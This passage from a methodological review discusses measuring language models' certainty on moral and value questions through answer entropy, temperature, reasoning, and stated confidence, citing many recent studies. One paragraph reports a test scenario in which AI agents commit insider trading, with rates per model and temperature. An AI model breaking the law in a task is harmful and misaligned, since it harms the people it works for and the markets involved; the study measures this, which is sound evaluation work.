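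They gave the survey to 28 models at a temperature of 1. To test how much wording mattered, they presented every scenario in six forms, using three styles of question (choose A or B, repeat the preferred option, or say yes or no to preferring one action over the other), each with the actions in both orders. They collected ten replies per form for the ambiguous scenarios and five for the clear ones.

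Their main measure is marginal action entropy, the entropy of the answer shares after averaging them over all the wordings. It is the sum of two parts: the average entropy of the individual wordings, which measures variation within a wording, and the remainder, which measures variation across wordings. Kwon and colleagues split the total entropy for trolley problems in the same way, but by scenario instead of wording.

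Suppose a model answers "tell the truth" every time under five wordings of a question, but only four times in ten under a sixth. Its average share is 0.9, so its marginal entropy is 0.47 bits. Variation within wordings accounts for 0.16 bits of this, and the remaining 0.31 comes from the difference between the sixth wording and the other five. A model that answered "tell the truth" nine times in ten under every wording would have the same marginal entropy, but all of it would come from variation within wordings.

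This split mattered on the clear scenarios, where most models nearly always chose the sensible action but six of the smallest had high marginal entropy. Three of these, from OpenAI, were fairly certain for any one form of the question but changed their answers with the option order and question style. The other three, from Google and the BigScience project, gave similarly mixed answers whatever the form. All six would seem uncertain from marginal entropy alone, but the OpenAI models' answers varied mainly because of the format.

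On the ambiguous scenarios, most models' answers had high entropy, as Scherrer and colleagues expected. But seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, averaged about 0.7 bits, or roughly an 80 to 20 split. Four of the seven also agreed closely with each other. For example, all four preferred refusing to help the mother die and continuing a revolution that would get some people killed. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences produced these leanings.

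The figures are less exact than they look, partly because small samples distort the split between variation within a wording and variation between wordings. If a model chooses an action with probability 0.9 under every wording, and each wording gets five replies, the estimated entropy within a wording averages 0.32 bits. The marginal entropy, which is calculated from all 30 replies, averages 0.44 bits. The gap looks like sensitivity to wording, even though the model has none.

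The other is the treatment of replies that didn't pick an action, such as refusals. Scherrer and colleagues dropped these, and if a form produced no valid reply at all, they recorded an even split. A model that always picked the same action under five forms and gave no valid reply under the sixth would score 0.41 bits.

### How much later models vary

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, applied the measure to GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. They started from 300 subjective questions, 200 of them from MoralChoice, and told the models to take a clear stance. Mean entropies over repeated replies were close to zero, ranging from 0.015 to 0.030 bits. They call this marginal action entropy, but they calculated it by repeating a single prompt, so it measures variation within one wording.

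The figures are low partly because Carro and colleagues discarded every question on which any of the four models changed its answer to a paraphrase. Those are probably the questions where repeated answers would have varied most. This left 145 of the original 300 questions, and the published averages fit the 145 rather than the 300. With six replies per question, one reply that differs from the other five gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. Four such questions out of 145 would produce GPT-4o's average exactly, and the other models' averages fit three to five questions with any variation at all. So on questions where paraphrasing didn't change their answers, the models also almost always gave the same answer when asked again.

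Newer models can still be quite undecided on unfamiliar dilemmas. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) put nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, into simulated jobs. In one, a financial service tells the model to link to the privacy policy when people ask about their data, but a prospective customer clearly wants a direct answer. They wrote five paraphrases at each of five levels of data sensitivity, from names and email addresses up to medical records, and ran each of the 25 versions 100 times.

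They scored decisiveness as $1 - 4p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of runs in which the model disclosed the details. This equals the $(2p-1)^2$ that Kwon and colleagues used for confidence, but applied to counts of answers. Six of the nine models scored below 0.20, about the score for a 72 to 28 split. The exceptions included Claude Sonnet 4.6, which disclosed the details almost every time, and Kimi K2.6, which followed its instructions in 85 to 90% of runs.

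Libert and colleagues say that, for the six undecided models, the same prompt produced opposite verdicts about half the time. This doesn't follow from their score, because they averaged $p$ over the five paraphrases before calculating the score. A model that always disclosed under some paraphrases and never under others would also score low, and in their data paraphrasing alone sometimes moved a model's rate by more than 90 percentage points. The low scores are good evidence of high marginal entropy, meaning entropy across all the paraphrases pooled together, but not of high entropy when the wording is fixed.

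### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before giving an answer. Suppose a researcher asks such a model to choose between A and B. In 70% of runs the reasoning ends in favour of A, in 30% it ends in favour of B, and either way the model then writes the matching letter with a probability of 0.99. In any single run, the final token looks almost certain, with an entropy of 0.08 bits. But the probability that the model answers A is a sum over all the reasoning traces it might write:

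$$P(\text{A}) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{A} \mid r) = 0.7 \times 0.99 + 0.3 \times 0.01 \approx 0.70$$

Here $P(r)$ is the probability of reasoning trace $r$. The entropy of the answer is 0.89 bits, about eleven times the estimate from the final token. The model's reasoning has already settled the answer by the time it writes the letter, so the letter's probability mostly measures how reliably the answer follows from the reasoning.

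There are far too many possible traces to add up, so researchers sample some and either count the final answers or average the final token probabilities. Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, prove that the two methods converge on the same value at a temperature of 1. For any given preceding text, the chance of choosing A is the probability of A at the point where the model gives its answer, renormalized over the options. Averaging that probability over all the texts the model might write therefore gives the overall chance of choosing A.

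They tested this on GPT-4o with a question about shopping, not values. The model chose between two brands of diapers, or neither, at 16 different prices, with 1,000 runs at each price. Its replies began in different ways, and the brand name appeared about six tokens in on average. At every price, the average probability of a choice was almost identical to the share of runs in which the model made that choice.

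In that experiment, averaging probabilities also gave a variance about 24 times lower than counting answers, so one run was as informative as roughly 24 counted answers. This advantage depends on the token probabilities being spread across the possible answers within each run. In the example with A and B, the probability is 0.99 in some runs and 0.01 in others, which is hardly more informative than the answer itself, and averaging would save only about 5% of the runs. When a model's reasoning already settles its answer, researchers might as well count answers, which they can do without access to token probabilities.

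Some evidence suggests that reasoning makes answers less consistent. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B compare pairs of countries on traits such as which has better "vibes" or the more interesting culture. The model picked the same country in both orders of the options 87.7% of the time when it answered immediately, and 81.6% of the time when it could reason first. These figures combine sampling variation with any bias toward the option listed first or second, and they come from one model. They therefore don't show that reasoning generally raises entropy, but they are evidence against assuming that it makes answers steadier.

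### Temperature and a one-word answer

If the answer is a single token, the effect of temperature follows directly from the softmax formula. The probabilities of two answers share the same denominator, so it cancels when one is divided by the other:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{A}}}{p_{\text{B}}} = \ln\frac{e^{z_{\text{A}}/T}}{e^{z_{\text{B}}/T}} = \frac{z_{\text{A}} - z_{\text{B}}}{T}$$

Temperature divides the log-odds. For the model that answers "No" to the comforting-lie question with a probability of 0.80, this gives:

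| Temperature | Log-odds | Odds | Probability of "No" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.77 | 16 to 1 | 0.94 | 0.32 bits |
| 1 | 1.39 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.72 bits |
| 2 | 0.69 | 2 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.92 bits |

All three rows have the same logits, but the entropy nearly triples from the top row to the bottom. At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the most likely token, so in principle the entropy is zero on every question, however close the probabilities were.

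Raising the temperature moves the answer probabilities closer to an even split but never past it, so the favoured answer stays the same. With two options, the order of questions from most to least certain also stays the same. A researcher who knows the temperature can undo its effect by multiplying the log-odds by $T$.

In practice, correcting for temperature requires enough replies to estimate the log-odds. Sampled ten times, this model gives the same reply every time in 11% of cases at a temperature of 1 and in 55% of cases at 0.5. No correction can recover the log-odds from ten identical replies.

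High temperatures cause a different problem. Because the formula applies to every token in the vocabulary, they also move probability from the labels to thousands of unlikely tokens. The model in the earlier example put 0.12 on "A", 0.48 on "B" and 0.40 on everything else. If that 0.40 were spread evenly over 400 tokens, a temperature of 2 would reduce the two labels' combined probability from 0.60 to 0.08. The renormalized probability of "B" would look reasonable at 0.67, but fewer than one reply in ten would start with a label.

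Setting every model to the same temperature doesn't put them on the same scale either, as Huang's results at a temperature of 1 showed.

### Why the rule fails when other text comes first

The derivation assumes that the model samples its answer in one draw. If the model writes other text first, temperature also affects every token of that text, and so changes which texts precede the answer.

Suppose a model starts its reasoning about the comforting lie with one of three words. "Honesty" has a probability of 0.4 and always leads to "no". "Kindness" and "grief" have a probability of 0.3 each and always lead to "yes". At a temperature of 1, the model answers "yes" 60% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, this falls to 53%, because "honesty" is the most likely first word, and lowering the temperature makes it more likely still. The one-token rule would instead predict a rise to 69%. At a temperature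 close to 0, the model always starts with "honesty", so the majority answer changes from "yes" to "no".

For the same reason, the proof by Sun and Zhang covers only a temperature of 1 with no restriction on which tokens the software can draw. They warn that at other temperatures even the average of the token probabilities may not converge on its value at 1, because the tokens leading up to the choice come from a different distribution. So a researcher can't convert the answers a reasoning model gave at 0.7 into those it would have given at 1, and the only reliable way to find out is to run the model again at 1.

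### How large the effect of temperature is

Two experiments with models that wrote text before deciding seem to disagree about how much temperature matters.

Trhlik and colleagues repeated their country comparisons at temperatures of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and compared the results with those at 1. They had the model compare every pair among 15 countries on six traits, in five settings such as writing a news article or a Reddit post, and turned the results into rankings. The rankings hardly changed. At a temperature of 0, their average correlation with the rankings at 1 was 0.976, and countries moved by about half a place on average. At the other temperatures, the correlations were at least 0.992. Of 150 tests for a difference in the underlying choices, 8 were significant, about as many as expected by chance.

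Libert and colleagues used a published scenario in which an AI agent can commit insider trading. They ran each of seven models 300 times at each of eleven temperatures from 0 to 1. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the law in 5.3% of runs at a temperature of 0 and in 53.3% at 0.6. Qwen3 235B's rate rose from 1.7% to about 30%, and Mistral Small 3.2's stayed between 59% and 76%. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B essentially never broke the law at any temperature.

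Most of the disagreement probably comes from the researchers measuring different things. A ranking depends on which country wins each comparison, and a country that wins 80% of the time at one temperature and 94% at another wins at both. The rankings could therefore stay the same while the entropies changed a lot. Trhlik and colleagues' result is reassuring about what a model prefers, but it is weak evidence about how certain the model is. The violation rates are more relevant because they convert directly into entropies. DeepSeek's entropy was 0.30 bits at a temperature of 0 and almost exactly 1 bit at 0.6.

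The two experiments also differ in how many questions they asked. Trhlik and colleagues averaged over thousands of comparisons, so a few large changes would barely affect the overall result. Libert and colleagues tested one scenario, and for four of the seven models the rate either stayed at zero or stayed high. Temperature can have a large effect on a given model's answer to a given question, but these two experiments don't show how common that is.

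DeepSeek's results also illustrate how the one-token rule fails. Under that rule, a rate below 50% can only rise toward 50% as the temperature goes up, but DeepSeek's rate peaked at a temperature of 0.6 and then fell.

Its rate of 5.3% at a temperature of 0 is also odd because a model that always took the most likely token would give the same answer in all 300 runs, making the rate 0% or 100%. When Libert and colleagues repeated whole sets of 300 runs, the rates differed by 3 to 10 points, and lowering the temperature didn't reduce this. Sun and Zhang likewise found that GPT-4o's token probabilities varied between identical requests at a temperature of 0, and suggest that how OpenAI runs the model may be the cause. Whatever causes the variation, entropy at a temperature of 0 doesn't measure how the model's probabilities are divided between the answers.

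A temperature of 1 is the best default for measuring certainty, because answers then occur as often as the model's probabilities imply. For predicting how a deployed product will behave, the product's own temperature makes more sense, which is why Libert and colleagues used 0.7 in their main experiments.

### What a study has to report

Two entropies are comparable only if the researchers obtained them in the same way, so a study has to report at least the following:

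- **Replies per wording.** The reader needs the number of replies and an interval around each estimate. For questions where every reply agreed, an upper limit is more informative than a zero.
- **Wordings.** A study should give the entropy within a wording and the variation across wordings separately, along with how many wordings it used and how it weighted them. Libert and colleagues also subtract the variation between paraphrases that sampling error alone would cause, which reduces the distortion from small samples.
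- **Sampling settings.** These include the temperature and top-p, a setting that restricts the software to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. With top-p at 0.9, an answer with a probability of 0.95 is the only one the software can draw, and the entropy is zero. "Default settings", which is all that Carro and colleagues report, leaves the reader to find out what the defaults were at the time.
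- **Reasoning.** The study should state whether the model reasoned first and how much it could write. If the entropy comes from token probabilities, it should also state whether the researchers averaged them over many traces or read them from one.
- **Categories.** Scherrer and colleagues had two categories, so their maximum was 1 bit. Carro and colleagues added a third for replies without a clear stance, which raises the maximum to 1.58 bits. Normalized entropy, which divides by the maximum, makes the scales match, but it can't make up for one study counting refusals and neutral answers while another drops them.
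- **Units.** Some researchers use natural logarithms instead of base 2, which gives entropy in nats. One nat is 1.44 bits. The 0.7 bits in MoralChoice corresponds to a split of about 80 to 20, whereas 0.69 nats is an even split.

Publishing the number of replies in each category under each wording would cover several of these at once, because other researchers could recalculate the entropies with their own categories, weights and corrections. They still couldn't tell from the counts what the model would have answered at a different temperature or with less room to reason.

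## What a model's reported confidence means on a value question

Asking a model how certain it is is simpler than inferring its certainty from token probabilities or repeated answers. Getting this verbalized confidence takes one extra line in the prompt and works even when a provider returns no token probabilities. But it is hard to know what the reported number refers to, and harder on value questions than on factual ones.

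### Ways of asking

Researchers mostly use four formats. For the comforting-lie question, they might produce replies like these:

| Format | Possible reply | When the model reports its confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "No. 95%" | With the answer or afterwards |
| Rating | "No. 4 out of 5" | Usually with the answer |
| Phrase | "No. Very likely right" | With the answer or afterwards |
| Percentage for each option | "Yes 15%, no 85%" | The percentages are the answer |

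In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) asked the model to give, in a single reply, its best guess and the percentage probability that the guess was correct. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) instead showed the model an answer and then asked for a percentage.

Models usually give a confidence rating along with their answer. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, asked for a moral verdict and a rating from 1 to 5 in the same reply. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), however, the model rates its confidence about a yes/no question without writing an answer.

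Some studies ask models to state their confidence in words. In *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had models pick one of three sentences, from "not very certain" to "extremely certain", along with each moral choice, and asked them again after a debate. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) asks for confidence after the model has answered, in a separate request that shows the model its own answer. The prompt offers ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and assigns each a tenth of the probability scale, so every phrase has a defined numerical meaning.

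Giving a percentage for each option makes the model consider the alternatives. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) notes that a model asked for a single number can focus on the answer it already prefers. But the percentage format is ambiguous on survey questions. *Speak vs. Know* uses it for questions such as how important family is in your life, and a model could easily read the request for percentages as a question about how people's answers divide.

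When a model is asked for its confidence after an answer has been given, that answer doesn't have to be its own. Kim and Kang replaced the model's guess with other answers and had it write only the probability. Its confidence barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones. A similar check works on value questions because it doesn't require a correct answer. The researcher supplies "no" as the answer in one conversation and "yes" in another, and asks each time how likely the answer is to be right. If the model reports 90% both times, the number can't be its degree of certainty about the question.

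### The report is generated text

The model generates "95%" like any other text, so nothing guarantees that the number matches the probability it gave to "No". Training might link the two, but it might also teach the model to imitate how confident people write. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that stated confidence may be this kind of learned rhetoric.

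There is good evidence that a model's reported confidence on factual questions reflects internal information about its answer. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B, mainly on trivia questions. They found information about confidence at the line break right after the answer, before the model had read any request to rate itself. When they replaced the activations there with ones from a question where the model had reported low confidence, its reported confidence fell, even though the question and answer stayed the same. The same kinds of intervention just before the answer, at the point that produces its first token, had no effect.

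Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in reported confidence, compared with 38% for the activations at the line break. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model separately evaluates how well the answer fits the question. But they tested only trivia, mathematics and exam questions, where a good fit mostly means a true answer. On a value question, a similar evaluation might track what is right, what people usually say, or what an assistant is supposed to say.

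### Most reports fall on a few numbers

Models also use few of the values on the confidence scale. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, had Qwen3-32B label film-review excerpts from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative and report its confidence. Across the whole dataset, it used only eight values: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98%. More than half of its reports were 95%.

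Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found the same pattern in newer models. On a scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100 on 68.4% of questions. If it reported 100 as often on value questions, at least 47% of all pairs of questions would be tied (0.684² ≈ 0.47), and a researcher could not tell from these reports which answer in each of those pairs was more certain.

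Changing the scale on which a model reports its confidence helps a little. For every model, confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. A scale from 0 to 5 was the worst, which is a reason to be wary of the 1 to 5 ratings in some moral studies. When the scale started at 60, reported confidence still bunched near the top, so the models didn't adjust much to the range they were given.

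Merdjanovska and colleagues propose a repair that uses the probabilities of the digits. When a model writes "95", it also gave some probability to other digits in each position. Their method takes the average digit in each position, weighted by probability:

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d \cdot P(x_1 = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \cdot P(x_2 = d)$$

Two identical confidence reports can have different weighted scores, which average the possible values of each digit by their probabilities. Suppose a model writes "95" on two value questions. On both, the units digit is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, which contributes 4 points. On the first question, the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.98 and 8 with probability 0.02, for a total score of 93.8. On the second, the tens digit probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, for a total of 90.0.

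The formula is an approximation, because the units digit depends on the tens digit. If the model in the second case would always have followed an 8 with a 0, the true average would be 88.4. The provider returns probabilities only for the text the model wrote, so the researcher can't see what would have followed the 8.

The repair raised the number of distinct confidence values on the film reviews from 8 to 630. It improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones only slightly, from 0.661 to 0.670 on average over four datasets, where 0.5 is chance. The gap between confidence and accuracy hardly changed. The repair is therefore useful for breaking ties but not for correcting overconfidence.

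The formula also requires token probabilities and a model that writes each digit as a separate token. As written, it doesn't cover 100, the number Gemini 3.1 Pro reports most often. Without token probabilities, a researcher can average the reports from several runs. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that averaging four runs worked about as well but took four times as much compute.

### From phrases to numbers

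Phrases avoid the clustering on 95 seen with percentages, but to compare the two, a researcher has to know what number each phrase stands for. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to convert eleven phrases into numbers from 0 to 100, ten times each, and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people.

The models put the phrases in the same order as people do, and nearly always gave the expected numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the other phrases, models tended to give higher numbers than people. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. People disagree among themselves about this word, some taking it to mean close to zero and others close to fifty. If a model calls its verdict "likely" to be right, a conversion table based on people will therefore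 tend to give a lower number than the model would.

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether the conversion works in both directions. They gave each model a number, asked for a phrase to describe it, and then asked in a separate request what number the phrase stood for. On average, GPT-5.5's answer was off by 4.5 points, Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 15. A model that ignored the phrase and always answered 50 would be off by about 25 points. Four models did worse, including GPT-5.4 nano and Mistral-7B, so converting their phrases to numbers is of little use.

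These results are for phrases in isolation. Petridis and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Belem and colleagues that models give the same phrase a higher number when it describes a statement they treat as true. A model that treats the comforting lie as wrong might therefore give "likely" a higher number in "it is likely that this lie is wrong" than in "it is likely that this lie is right". The conversion from phrase to number would then depend partly on the attitude the researcher was trying to measure.

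### What 80% can be checked against

On factual questions, a researcher can compare confidence with accuracy. If a model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence and 80 are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

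Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. In Dai and Wang's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 79% of the questions where it reported a confidence of 100, a gap of 21 points.

For value questions, acc(b) is undefined because there is no agreed answer to score against. *Position* (2026), which proposes training models to be consistent with themselves, notes that calibration, unlike the paper's other consistency checks, needs an outside source of truth. If researchers counted a verdict as correct when most people share it, they would be testing how well the model predicts opinion, and a model that was 90% sure of a minority view would score as overconfident.

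Calibration also requires the stated confidence to be about the same claim as the answer, and often it isn't when a model takes no side. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) tested fourteen models that were told to report a confidence of 0 whenever they had given no factual answer. The typical model did so only about 36% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 often reported values such as 0.95 to 0.98, plausibly because they were confident in the decision not to answer. If a model replies "it depends" to the comforting-lie question and adds "95% sure", it may be sure that the question has no general answer rather than sure about the lie.

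### Three prompts that separate the readings

Suppose a model answers "no" to the comforting-lie question and reports that it is 80% sure. The number could express clarity (this is my view), correctness (this is the right view) or a guess at how many people would agree. A researcher could try to separate these by having the model answer "yes" or "no" and then adding one of three follow-up questions:

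- For clarity: "From 0 to 100, how sure are you that the answer you gave is your settled view, whether or not it is the right one?"
- For correctness: "From 0 to 100, how sure are you that the answer you gave is the right one, whether or not other people agree?"
- For agreement: "Out of 100 randomly chosen adults in the UK, how many would give the same answer as you did?"

Each follow-up should have its own conversation, because a model that has just written 80 may repeat it. A fourth conversation would ask only "How confident are you?", and the researcher would check which of the other three numbers this one follows most closely over many questions. The best questions are those where the readings should produce different numbers, such as ones where polls show that the model's usual answer is unpopular. If the model writes 95 every time, the researcher can't tell which reading it uses.

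The readings also differ in how a researcher could check them. A researcher can compare an estimate of agreement with a poll, and can test clarity by asking the model again later, since a settled view should stay the same. For correctness, a researcher can check only for coherence. For example, a model shouldn't be surer that lying is always wrong than that a particular lie is wrong, because the first claim implies the second. But a model could pass every such check and still be confident in bad values.

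### Evidence that confidence tracks disagreement

The closest evidence comes from Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*. They had three GPT models rate 144 scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical) and report their confidence in each rating from 1 to 7. They also collected ratings from 727 people in the US.

All three models were less confident about scenarios on which people disagreed more. The correlation between confidence and the spread of human ratings was −.44 for GPT-5, −.32 for GPT-4o-mini and −.22 for GPT-3.5. Confidence was much worse at predicting how far the model's own rating was from the human average. GPT-5's confidence had almost no correlation with this distance, and GPT-4o-mini was further from the average when it was more confident.

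This pattern fits the idea that models partly report how much agreement they expect, but it has other possible explanations. The prompt asked about confidence last, after three questions about how confusing people would find the scenario and how much their ratings would vary. Those questions could have led the models to base their confidence on disagreement. Extreme ratings could also contribute to the pattern. When nearly everyone rates an act as extremely unethical, the ratings have little room to spread, and a model might report high confidence simply because its own rating is extreme.

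Even without these problems, the correlation wouldn't rule out that the model is reporting its confidence in being right. Such a model could also report less confidence on divisive questions, because disagreement among thoughtful people is a reason to doubt one's own view. In the experiments by Petrocelli and colleagues, feedback about how many others agreed changed how sure people were that their views were correct. The three prompts would help because the one about correctness includes an instruction to set agreement aside.

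### Confidence with and without reasoning

Reasoning before answering might change reported confidence, and Madur collected the data to test this. Madur gave 100 moral scenarios to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each model answered every scenario three times in an instant mode and three times in a thinking mode, which lets the same underlying model reason first. Each reply included a verdict, a confidence rating from 1 to 5, and a label for the ethical theory behind the verdict, such as utilitarian.

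Verdicts changed little between instant mode and thinking mode. Thinking reversed the majority verdict on 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek and 9% for Qwen. Overall agreement between the models was 0.78 in instant mode and 0.79 in thinking mode, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

On the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed in instant mode, the average number of agreeing pairs, out of a possible ten, rose from 5.4 to 6.7 when the models used thinking. But Madur selected these scenarios for that disagreement, so agreement would probably have risen somewhat on a second measurement even if thinking had no effect. Four of the 79 scenarios with unanimous verdicts also lost their unanimity, as one would expect if part of the change was chance.

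Madur doesn't report whether thinking made the models more or less confident overall, but does print some individual replies. All five models approved of diverting a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of five, with confidence ratings of 3 from Claude, 4 from Qwen and 5 from the others. On pushing a stranger off a footbridge to stop the trolley, Gemini approved with a rating of 5, while the other four disapproved with ratings of 4. None of the ten ratings is below 3, even though the footbridge case is a standard example of a contested dilemma. Claude was less confident on the case where all the models agreed than on the one where they split, which is the opposite of what we would expect if its ratings simply estimated agreement.

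There are reasons to expect thinking to change the confidence ratings even when it doesn't change the verdict. The prompt lists the confidence rating before the written justification, so a model in instant mode would normally rate its confidence before giving any reasons. The labels for ethical theories, which are also self-reports, changed on 9% to 19% of scenarios, and for every model they changed more often than the verdicts. But a model could choose among six labels and only two verdicts, so the labels had more ways to change.

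Madur released all 2,963 usable replies, so other researchers could make the comparison. They would need to look at each model separately, because Claude averaged 33 reasoning tokens in thinking mode and Qwen averaged 2,639. They would also need to separate the scenarios where the verdict stayed the same from those where it flipped. Otherwise, a model that moves from a confident "permissible" to an equally confident "not permissible" would show no change.

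## How well the three measures agree

If token probability, answer entropy and stated confidence all measure a model's certainty, they should agree on which questions the model is certain about. Psychologists use the term convergent validity when different measures of the same thing correlate. It matters more than usual here because value questions have no answer key to show which measure to trust.

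### What would count as agreement

Agreement should mean that the measures rank many questions put to one model in the same order of certainty. The usual statistic is the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures order the questions identically, 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Entropy is high when certainty is low, so its sign has to be flipped before computing the correlation.

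Measures can also agree on the top answer, or on the overall level of certainty, without ranking the questions alike. Suppose a model answers "no" to three questions, and compare two sets of confidence reports it might give:

| Should you... | Token probability of "no" | Confidence, set 1 | Confidence, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| tell the grieving daughter a comforting lie? | 0.80 | 70% | 95% |
| break a promise to a friend? | 0.90 | 75% | 90% |
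| read your partner's messages? | 0.97 | 80% | 85% |

The top answer is "no" throughout. The reports in set 1 average 75%, well below the average token probability of 0.89, but they put the questions in the same order (a correlation of 1). The reports in set 2 average 90%, very close to the average token probability, but they put the questions in reverse order (a correlation of −1). A researcher looking for the model's firmest values would reach the same conclusion from either measure with set 1, but opposite conclusions with set 2.

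The questions must also be ranked separately for each model. Suppose one model always gives its answer a probability of 0.95 and reports 95% confidence, while another always gives 0.70 and reports 80%. Pooling their answers produces a perfect correlation, even though each model's probability and confidence are the same for every question. This is a real risk because Kwon and colleagues found that confidence on trolley problems varied more between models than between moral dimensions.

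When a model answers in one word at a temperature of 1, answer entropy and token probability agree for a trivial reason: they are two estimates of the same quantity. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) relies on this. It calculates ratings of 78 moral dilemmas from first-token probabilities for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.5, which doesn't return them, and estimates that model's ratings from 20 replies per dilemma. This is reasonable, though 20 replies give only a coarse estimate. A high correlation between the two measures in such cases mostly shows that the sample is large enough, and isn't evidence that either one measures certainty.

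### How unreliable measures hide agreement

Two measures of the same thing can correlate weakly just because each is noisy. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that isn't noise, which researchers usually estimate by measuring twice and correlating the results. For answer entropy, they could collect two separate batches of replies to every question. Noise then lowers the correlation between two measures, an effect called attenuation:

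$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

If the true correlation between two measures is 0.8 and their reliabilities are $R_1 = 0.6$ and $R_2 = 0.5$, the observed correlation is $0.8 \times \sqrt{0.6 \times 0.5} \approx 0.44$. With the same reliabilities, even a true correlation of 1 would appear as only about 0.55.

Researchers can also reverse the formula, dividing 0.44 by 0.55 to recover 0.8. This requires good estimates of the reliabilities. If they were wrongly estimated at 0.3 and 0.4, the corrected correlation would be 1.27, which is impossible. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If a model favours whichever answer is listed as option A, and the researcher always lists "no" as option A, the token probabilities and the repeated answers will share that error and agree more than they should.

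Reliability also depends on whether the question is reworded between measurements. Reading a token probability twice from the same prompt gives nearly the same number, so its reliability looks close to 1, but two wordings of the question can give quite different numbers. A researcher who wants to know how certain a model is about lying, rather than about one sentence on lying, needs the reliability across wordings.

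Stated confidence can be very unreliable, in that different ways of asking for it can give results that barely correlate. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models factual and mathematical questions and collected confidence in three formats. These were a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. They had set 0.60 in advance as the lowest acceptable correlation between formats. The correlations were 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and the answer-or-pass choice, and −0.07 between numbers and the answer-or-pass choice.

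Under those scoring rules, answering has a higher expected score than declining to answer whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds. The models reported a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, but declined to answer in 27% of those cases.

Ghosh and colleagues also found that stated confidence had almost no correlation (0.09) with the agreement among sampled answers or with a classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Measurement noise probably explains some of this. If we take 0.13 as the reliability of stated confidence and assume 0.5 for the other measure, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.20. The observed figure is lower still, and correcting it for noise gives only about 0.34, so on these rough assumptions the rest of the disagreement is real. The largest of these models has 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may well do better.

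### Token probabilities and stated percentages on survey questions

The most direct comparison on value questions uses the World Values Survey, which polls more than 1,000 people in each of 66 countries and regions on topics such as religion, politics and ethics. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) selected 144 opinion questions from the survey, dropping those that depend on personal experience or have objective answers. They measured a model's opinions only by its verbalized distribution, the percentages it writes when asked how answers divide among the options, because earlier work had found that this matches human answers more closely than token probabilities do.

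In *Speak vs. Know*, from October 2026, the same three researchers checked whether the written percentages fit what the model would answer. They read the token probabilities of the option letters from one prompt and the percentages from another, and compared the two on the survey's questions. These are the results without a persona, that is, without telling the model to answer as a member of some group:

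| Model | Questions with the same top answer | Normalized entropy, token probabilities | Normalized entropy, written percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.1% | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 61.1% | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 56.2% | 0.42 | 0.87 |

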